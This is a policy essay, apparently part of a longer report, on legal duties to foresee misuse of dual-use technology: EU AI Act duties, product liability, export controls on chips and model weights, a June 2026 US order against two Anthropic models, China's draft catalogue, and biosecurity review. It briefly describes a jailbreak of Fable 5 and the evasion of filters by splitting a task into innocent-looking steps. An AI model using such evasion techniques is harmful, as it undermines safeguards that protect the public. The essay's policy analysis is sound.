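Federal guidance is more detailed but voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes the draft as advice mainly for the "initial developer" on threat models, evaluation, deployment, monitoring,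 response and disclosure. A threat model describes who might misuse something, by what steps, and with what result.

NIST's guidance on the misuse risks of dual-use AI models has not moved past its second draft. In March 2026, Werner (2024) added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* saying the project was active as of August 2025, which is weak evidence that anyone is still working on it. A plaintiff could still cite the draft in court as evidence of what a careful developer does.

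### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties start at different times. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them and added new bans. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026). The table shows the resulting timetable, taken from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the date for the Union's new product liability rules.

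| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, and new labelling rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products placed on the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk AI systems |
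| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI systems built into regulated products |

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), reasonably foreseeable misuse under the Act is use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The user need not intend harm. For example, a doctor who lets an app meant to summarise visits choose a treatment could be misusing it in this sense.

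Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse and disclose them to the organisations that use the systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for a listed area, such as education or the courts. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover an object detector adapted solely for attack drones.

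Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, disclaiming high-risk uses in the terms of service will not protect a provider if its other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

The strictest duties before release fall on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate such models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties:

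1. The provider identifies risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It must also look for other systemic risks that the model's capabilities might create.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, including with the tools that a product would give it, and by working through scenarios and estimating the harm. Outside evaluators take part, and the provider continues to collect evidence after release.
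3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers tied to the model's capabilities and a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
4. It applies safeguards in proportion to the risk, such as filtering training data, restricting access or releasing in stages. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon could be, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

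For these providers, failing to look for misuse is itself a breach. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, access models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code's approach to misuse is generally sound but doubt that it will work well for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, but misusers hide their purpose and can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that the Act leaves too much to the industry's discretion. A provider that wants to release a model has an interest in finding the risk acceptable, so the Act's effect depends heavily on how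 closely the AI Office checks that judgment.

The new ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, directly covers sexual fakes of real people, which are not among the Code's four mandatory risks. It can apply to a system even if the provider never intended such content. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the ban covers systems for which this content is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. It also covers systems without adequate safeguards, where adequacy is judged in light of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The ban comes close to a legal duty to foresee this misuse at design time. The provider of a ready-made face-swapping app has much more to do under the ban than the author of code that needs substantial work before it can produce sexual content.

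### Product liability in the European Union

The AI Act mainly governs dealings between companies and regulators, whereas the new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. Covington (2025) notes that the directive imposes liability regardless of fault, covers AI and other software, and includes psychological harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their laws, and the previous rules will still apply to products already on the market by then.

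Makers of defective components are among the possible defendants under the EU's product liability directive, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform Key Impacts for Tech Companies*. The directive resembles the American doctrine in letting a component maker defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer.

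The victim must still prove that a product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the product could reasonably be expected to be used. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by a machine operator whose concentration lapses. Blackmail is very different from such a lapse. But if a product is defective, a third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A company that sold a medical app with a serious security flaw could therefore owe compensation for a patient's entire injury, even if a hacker had exploited the flaw. The directive is likely to matter more for misuse that depends on a flaw than for misuse of a product that works well.

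### Dividing duties along the supply chain

The AI Act assigns duties by role. If a downstream company changes a system's purpose and makes it high-risk, that company legally becomes the provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. Developers of components can therefore limit their duties by clearly stating in advance which uses they rule out, which takes little effort and helps honest integrators.

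*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends basing each organisation's responsibility on its contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm, rather than on its role alone. The business that uses the AI in a regulated activity would remain primarily responsible. This approach fits the facts of a supply chain better than fixed roles do, but it is less predictable, because a maker may not learn what its duties were until a regulator has worked out who knew what.

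Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers have far more leverage over misuse than the organisations that deploy agents, because providers decide when to release a capability, who gets access and how it is secured. They also find it concerning that the Act requires so little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to separate predictable risks, as in drug development, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots. A workable division of responsibility could follow, with upstream makers dealing with misuses that anyone could predict from the component itself, and downstream companies dealing with those that depend on their own product and customers.

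The main objection to heavy upstream duties is that they fall hardest on open-source makers, who often have no legal staff and cannot monitor or recall what they release. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the new ban became law, argued that providers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual fakes, should not be liable when third parties misuse a system or get around its safeguards.

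European law already partly answers the objection. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The AI Act releases providers of open general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. A volunteer who maintains a library therefore has little to fear from most of these rules. A small company that sells a product built on that library has more to fear, because it may have to compensate customers for a defect with nobody upstream able to share the cost.

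The objection also applies strongly to companies that publish the weights of very capable models. But these companies lose control of a model once they release it, so regulators could reasonably ask them for more testing and data filtering before release, and less monitoring afterwards, than they ask of a company that hosts its model.

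## Export controls on items with many uses

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. For decades, governments have used them to make exporters consider what foreign customers will do with ordinary goods. The controls protect the issuing country's security and foreign policy, so they do nothing about a blackmailer who lives in the same country as the maker. However, an exporter of cameras has much the same problem as the maker of an object detector, because most buyers are harmless and the product is the same whoever buys it.

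Unlike secondary liability, American export law does not give makers a reason to avoid looking for misuse, because the regulations count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

### A camera module for a buyer in Kyrgyzstan

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most American civilian items with possible military uses. Suppose a company in Ohio makes a palm-sized module with a daylight camera, a small processor and an object detector that follows whatever the user selects. Farmers put it on drones to count cattle, and a trading company in Kyrgyzstan orders 2,000 modules.

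The exporter first looks for the module on the Commerce Control List, a list-based control that describes items by their technical properties. For example, a thermal camera that produces more than nine frames a second generally belongs in a stricter entry than a slower one, which is harder to use for steering. The daylight module doesn't cross any such threshold, so it probably belongs in a lightly controlled entry or in the residual category for everything the list leaves out.

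Whether an item needs a licence also depends on its destination. A lightly controlled item needs no licence for most countries, including Kyrgyzstan. But since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send Russia anything on the control list, as well as many ordinary goods that are not on it.

The exporter then checks the recipient. End-user controls apply to named companies and people, and the best-known list is the Entity List. The trading company is two months old and appears on no list, but this is only weak reassurance because a smuggler can register a new company in days. The government also has to keep adding names. S&P Global (2026) reported in July, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the bureau had added nobody to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

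End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. An exporter that knows an item is for the Russian armed forces needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary. Such rules are called catch-all controls because they cover items that are not on any control list when the exporter knows of, or is told about, a forbidden end use or end user. If the Ohio company knows that its modules will go from Kyrgyzstan to a Russian drone factory, it needs a licence and will almost certainly not get one.

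Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so the exporter has to heed warning signs, which the bureau calls red flags. For example, the buyer might refuse to say what the modules are for, turn down installation help, give a freight forwarder as the final address, or run a business that has no use for cameras. The exporter can ask questions and go ahead if the answers make sense. If they don't, it should hold the shipment or apply for a licence. In this case, a two-month-old trading company wants 2,000 tracking modules in a country that borders Kazakhstan, which borders Russia. A careful exporter would at least ask which farms the modules are for.

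When the government knows something the exporter doesn't, it can send that company an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The bureau could tell the Ohio company to stop supplying this buyer, or all buyers in Kyrgyzstan, without publishing a rule. In August 2022 it used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of its best AI chips to China, weeks before it issued general rules. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that it can send these letters without the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions involve.

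Every step depends on the exporter being able to withhold the item from a buyer. If the Ohio company puts its detector on a public website for anyone to download, the software counts as published, and the regulations generally don't apply to it. The Russian factory can then download it and buy a camera elsewhere.

### Definitions that depend on purpose

The European Union has a catch-all control aimed at repression. Under its 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence to sell an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if the national authority has told it that the buyer may use the item for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter must notify the authority if its own checks reveal such a purpose, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Under the American rule on the Russian armed forces, the exporter's own knowledge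 is enough to trigger the licence requirement.

The European rule covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information or telecommunication systems. A kit for secretly reading phones qualifies, and a face-recognition library is a borderline case. A general object detector almost certainly does not qualify, even if a police force builds a surveillance system on it. Kalluri and colleagues traced surveillance patents back to ordinary computer-vision papers, and most of that research would also fall outside the definition.

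The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies much more on purpose to define what it covers. Under its general purpose criterion, all toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

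Under the criterion, chlorine became a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it on towns, even though water companies use it in large amounts and it appears on none of the convention's lists. These lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors must check, but they don't limit what the ban covers. Using a Novichok nerve agent as a weapon was already illegal when attackers did so in Salisbury in 2018, although states didn't add any of these agents to the schedules until 2019.

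The same logic would cover the new molecules that Urbina and colleagues generated by setting drug-discovery software to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Anyone who made one of them in order to poison people would be making a chemical weapon, even though no official had heard of the molecule and so could not have put it on a list. But the software is not a toxic chemical, and the convention does not require the software's maker to do anything before release.

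A purpose test classifies acts well but gives suppliers little advance warning. The requirement about types and quantities helps somewhat, because it replaces a guess about intentions with something an inspector can count. For example, a laboratory that says it makes reference samples does not need a tonne of material. The provider of a hosted model can similarly compare a customer's stated use with the number and kind of its requests, but the publisher of a software library sees neither the stated use nor the requests.

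### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only weakened versions, often with 40-bit keys. Key length looked like an ideal criterion for a control list because it was precise, officials could check it, and longer keys take more guesses to find.

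The 40-bit limit on exported encryption quickly became outdated. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, spent about eight days using spare computers to break a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser. Faster computers made 40-bit keys weaker each year, while foreign competitors sold stronger products. A 1999 survey at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

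Software was also hard to keep inside the country. Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters of a later version carried its source code out of the country on paper and scanned it back into computers. In January 2000 the government dropped most licensing requirements for retail encryption products and for published source code.

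The controls delayed strong encryption in mass-market products, which is presumably what the intelligence agencies wanted. Much of the harm fell on honest users, some of it years later. To satisfy the licensing rule, makers had added support for weak "export-grade" keys to their products. In 2015, 15 years after most of the rule had gone, researchers found that many browsers and websites would still accept these keys, and that an attacker could trick them into doing so.

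### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on common control lists, which each state puts into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the group added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences in order to take data or run someone else's instructions. The drafters knew that victims and researchers hold copies of such software, so they controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating it, and the technology for developing it, rather than the software itself.

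Security researchers thought the entry still covered their daily work. When they find a flaw in a program, they usually write a demonstration that exploits it and send this to the program's maker, often in another country. The demonstration and its explanation can look exactly like technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version of the entry with hardly any exceptions, and received more than 200 comments, mostly hostile. Under the proposal, a multinational company might have needed a licence for its staff in two countries to discuss a flaw in its own product. Later that year Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan. The organiser said the company had cited the legal complexity of the controls.

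The bureau withdrew the proposal and the United States went back to Wassenaar. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The resulting American rule took effect in March 2022 and allows most exports of these items without a licence. It still requires one for many government customers, and for anyone the exporter has reason to know will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

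The entry took more than eight years to become a workable American rule, and it became workable by relying less on what the software is and more on who wants it and why. Even then, a licence prevents misuse only if the government issuing it wants to. For example, Israel's defence ministry licensed exports of the phone spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

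### Western parts in Russian weapons

*Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, identified the makers of parts from 27 Russian weapons and other military systems recovered in Ukraine. It counted at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. At least 80 kinds were subject to American export controls. The others were largely ordinary parts also found in consumer and industrial electronics.

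These counts are good evidence that parts reached Russian weapon makers, but they reveal little about who failed to stop them. The name on a chip identifies its manufacturer, not the distributor that sold it on. Many parts also date from before the 2022 invasion, when the rules were looser. The counts also leave out the weapons Russia failed to build for lack of parts, because inspectors can only take apart weapons that were built.

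*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the Kyiv School of Economics and an international working group on sanctions, used trade records to show that Russia's imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Much of the trade went through third countries. But the controls did make the goods more expensive. According to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, the prices of controlled goods that Russia bought from China rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar Chinese exports elsewhere.

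The module from Ohio has real counterparts. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that finds targets by itself using a small Chinese computer built around an Nvidia Jetson module. Nvidia sells these modules for robots and cameras. Before one ends up in a drone, it may pass through a distributor, a Chinese integrator and a trading company, and Nvidia may have dealt only with the distributor.

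### From model weights to computing power

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the Diffusion Rule. It capped exports of advanced chips by country and added an entry for model weights to the export control list. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It took account of marginal risk by exempting closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because requiring a licence for those would have protected little that was not already available.

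Nobody had to comply with the entry. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the government never enforced it.

The document that repealed the list entry for weights also created a new end-use control on computing power. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. But those companies could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give such a company access to a significant volume of computing power.

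If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one. Exporters, chip foundries and data centres must all investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, but American-owned companies that file reports are exempt.

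The remote-access control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because the bureau thinks they pose less of a threat. This exemption depends entirely on end use, since the same chips can train a recommender system or a language model. A data centre that rents out whole machines would have to find out which one its customer is training, possibly without any right to look at the customer's data.

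The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule covers what companies from certain countries can train and run, but it does not address the misuse of models already released.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

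The United States had shelved the Diffusion Rule, so its export control list had no entry for AI models when it decided to restrict two of them. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two recently released models. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

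CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But S&P Global reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate American from foreign users at scale. A customer's account does not reliably show the nationality of the person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

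The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards of Fable 5. The company objected on several grounds:

- The method was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.
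- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and defenders used them for it every day.
- No provider can yet make a model that fully resists jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt almost every new release of a frontier model.
- The government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

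Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this argument, and outsiders could not examine the evidence it described. But its claim about GPT-5.5 concerns marginal risk, and somebody with access to both models could test it. The government's case is harder to assess. Kessler told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and said that another part of the Commerce Department carried out such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic later said that a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards triggered the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

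The government lifted the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, which said that Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place and removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic said that it would bring Fable 5 back gradually. Mythos 5 remained under an informal limit, since Anthropic said that it was cleared for release to American organisations but that access for further partners would be coordinated with the government.

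The order's legal basis was doubtful throughout. Harvard Law Review notes that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners. More fundamentally, using a hosted model may not count as an export at all. A "deemed export" to a foreigner's country can happen inside the United States, but only if someone releases controlled technology to that person. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

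The government could reply that a model's answers can leak its abilities. In distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the replies. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument fails under existing rules. The rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from one to something like its source code. Under another theory, a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for making a controlled item, but the letter named models, not answers.

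Members of Congress also objected. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow a new, voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release.

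That remark may explain the order's lasting effect better than its legal arguments do. Makers who are still designing a product can learn from a published rule what to test and what result to aim for. An unexplained letter gives a strong reason to consult officials early, but other makers can learn very little from it about which misuse they should have foreseen.

### Weights and free speech

Requiring a licence to publish software raises a constitutional objection in the United States, where courts are very reluctant to let the government approve speech in advance. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program, sued in 1995 for the right to publish it. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export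 rules in 2000 before the rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Neither case settles the status of model weights. The panel in Bernstein's case relied on people's ability to read source code and expressly did not rule on the form of a program that only machines read. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads as an argument. But researchers publish them to share what they have learned, and a model's output is text. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. A court could treat weights the same way.

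A related objection comes from sanctions law, where Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". Harvard Law Review reports that Legion Legaltech, which sued over the June order on 23 June, argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are such materials. That limit is in a different statute from the one that authorizes the export regulations, so the argument is stronger against a switch to sanctions than against the order itself. The export regulations have their own exception for published software, but Anthropic had sold access to its models without publishing them.

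### China's draft of October 2026

China has proposed a more detailed list. Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), a joint notice from the commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or come under foreign control. They must state the recipient, the destination and the intended use.

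The thresholds are in an annex. According to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the core technology of a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least two trillion parameters, or capabilities among the top ten in the world. Exporters need a licence for restricted technology. Agents have separate conditions, such as the ability to break a task into 20 or more steps at a given accuracy, or to coordinate 60 or more agents at once.

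Some entries depend on use or on data. High-performance agents built specially or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work are on the prohibited list, while similar technology for other purposes is only restricted. According to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from Chinese state media, the principle behind the rules is that a technology's treatment depends on where and for whom it works. A model of any size is also covered if its developer trained it on data that the state classes as important or core.

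新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's reasons for revising China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The prohibited technologies include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, which the ministry says could endanger everyone if malicious groups obtained it. Preventing misuse is probably not the only motive. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, an agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta before Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026. The controls on solar-panel manufacturing are also hard to explain as a way to prevent misuse by criminals.

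Under the draft, foreigners can use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without any export taking place, which is the opposite of the position in Lutnick's letter. The controls do not cover technology that is already public, and future open releases get automatic licences. The table compares the treatment of three ways of supplying a large model.

| How the maker supplies the model | Diffusion Rule, never enforced | US order of June 2026, withdrawn | China's draft |
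|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for foreign users | Outside the entry for weights | Licence needed | Not an export |
| Closed weights installed on foreign servers | Licence for the largest models, with exceptions for companies from allied countries | Licence needed | Licence needed, automatic in some cases, such as the maker's own cloud |
| Published weights | Outside the rule | Untested | Outside the controls if already public, automatic licence if new |

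荣 reports that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters, but that the exemptions leave only the closed ERNIE 5.0 under any real restriction, because the other two have open versions. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released open models and licensed technology abroad within a week of the announcement. Under these rules, a company that publishes its weights, and so can no longer stop misuse, has less paperwork than one that keeps them and sells installations to known customers.

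### What carries over to AI components

A control list needs a technical property that remains a reliable sign of danger. Encryption key length worked for only a few years, and computing operations or parameters will probably do no better, since developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the Chinese size threshold but ranks in the global top ten, according to 荣. Ranking models by capability solves that problem, but a developer cannot know at design time whether its model will be in the top ten on release day. A model can also drop out of the controls because a rival has published something better, even though a misuser could still do just as much with it.

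Control lists also miss most of the components that ordinary developers produce. A face-swapping library falls far below every threshold in these rules, and so does the detector that a Ukrainian teenager retrained for drones in 48 hours. A threshold low enough to include them would also include a large part of the world's software. Experience with intrusion software suggests that honest users would then apply for licences, give up useful work or wait years for exemptions.

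End-use and end-user rules suit components better in principle, because the harm depends on the use, but they work only if the seller knows the buyer. The provider of a hosted model has accounts, payment details and records of requests, and could look for red flags much as the Ohio company should. Some providers already choose to vet customers for their most sensitive models. A volunteer who publishes a component and sees only a download count has no customer to question, and a rule that required one would in practice forbid anonymous publication.

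The Russian case also shows why we should expect less even of companies that know their customers. A distributor can answer every question truthfully and still sell to someone who lies. AI makers often don't know their customers' users either, so a duty to check only the next buyer misses everyone after that buyer. Covering them would mean making each buyer check the next one, as the American rule on computing power tries to do.

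Published weights escape both kinds of control because they have no buyer and the exemptions for public information remove them from the lists. There are good reasons for these exemptions, including free speech, scientific exchange and the futility of licensing something that anyone can already copy. But licensing is futile in this way only after publication. Before publication, a single maker holds the weights and can still test, delay or withhold them, so a licence could in principle be required then. An American licence of this kind would have to survive the free-speech objection. China's draft requires a licence before publication but grants it automatically.

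### Where controls still have some effect

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the clearest case because few companies can make them, they are physical objects, and training a leading model takes large numbers of them. A few smuggled boxes of chips are easier to hide than a large data centre, which needs land, power and maintenance.

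Some evidence suggests that the chip controls slow their targets down. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. The causes Ahmed gives include export controls and a crackdown on distillation, so the chip controls would explain only part of the lag. A nine-month lag would give people more time to prepare defences against a newly dangerous ability, but it would not prevent the ability from spreading, particularly if the model that eventually catches up has open weights.

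Results also depend on enforcement, and American enforcement policy is unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and predicts something in between. The bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Penalties and higher prices can deter a trading company with small margins, but probably not an army that needs the parts whatever they cost.

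Governments can also control access to hosted models. Anthropic received the June letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all its customers. No government could cut off every user of an open model this way. But because the provider could not tell its users apart, American hospitals lost access along with foreign spies. Controls on particular customers or uses would do less damage, but they would require providers to know much more about their users than many now do.

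Export controls do not help much with small components. A detector or a voice-cloning model needs so little computing power that its maker can train it on chips that would not concern a licensing officer, and the person who misuses it may live in the same country as the maker.

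## Oversight of dual-use research

Export controls take effect when an item is about to leave the country, usually after its maker has finished designing it. Oversight of dual-use research in biology is meant to start earlier, while a researcher is still planning an experiment. It mainly addresses misuse of the results, although the newer American rules also cover laboratory accidents.

### Seven classes of experiment

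The system goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. It is usually called the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It proposed that experts review seven classes of experiment before the work began. Broadly, these are experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to treatment, make it more harmful or more contagious, let it infect new species, help it escape detection, or make it easier to use as a weapon.

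The classes describe outcomes, so a committee could apply them to a microbe that was not on any list. They are also concrete enough for researchers to recognise in a research plan. They work less well for unexpected results. For example, if the Australian mouse-virus team had filled in a form about its aims, the answers might have revealed nothing.

The Fink committee wanted universities to use their existing biosafety committees and wanted scientists to govern themselves as far as possible. It also asked for a national advisory board, which the government created in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board defined "dual use research of concern" as research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" keeps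 the category small, because almost any finding about how infections work might help a weapon maker after years of further research.

The government had still not turned this advice into a general requirement when two papers on bird flu reached the board in 2011.

### The bird-flu papers

Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had paid for the work. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in August 2011, and that autumn the government asked the advisory board to look at them.

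In December the board recommended unanimously that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Influenza researchers began their voluntary pause in January 2012. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February, mostly influenza specialists, favoured full publication after a delay. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, and supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

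The board reached opposite conclusions about the same experiments within four months. In that time, the teams had clarified their results, including how sick the ferrets became, and members had heard more about how the findings could help health workers watch for dangerous strains. Officials had also found no workable way to give the withheld details only to people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained in a letter that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication. It is hard to tell from outside how much each of these factors mattered.

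The Dutch government meanwhile treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and made him apply for a licence to send it to *Science*, which he received in April. A court later upheld the requirement, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the manuscript needed a licence.

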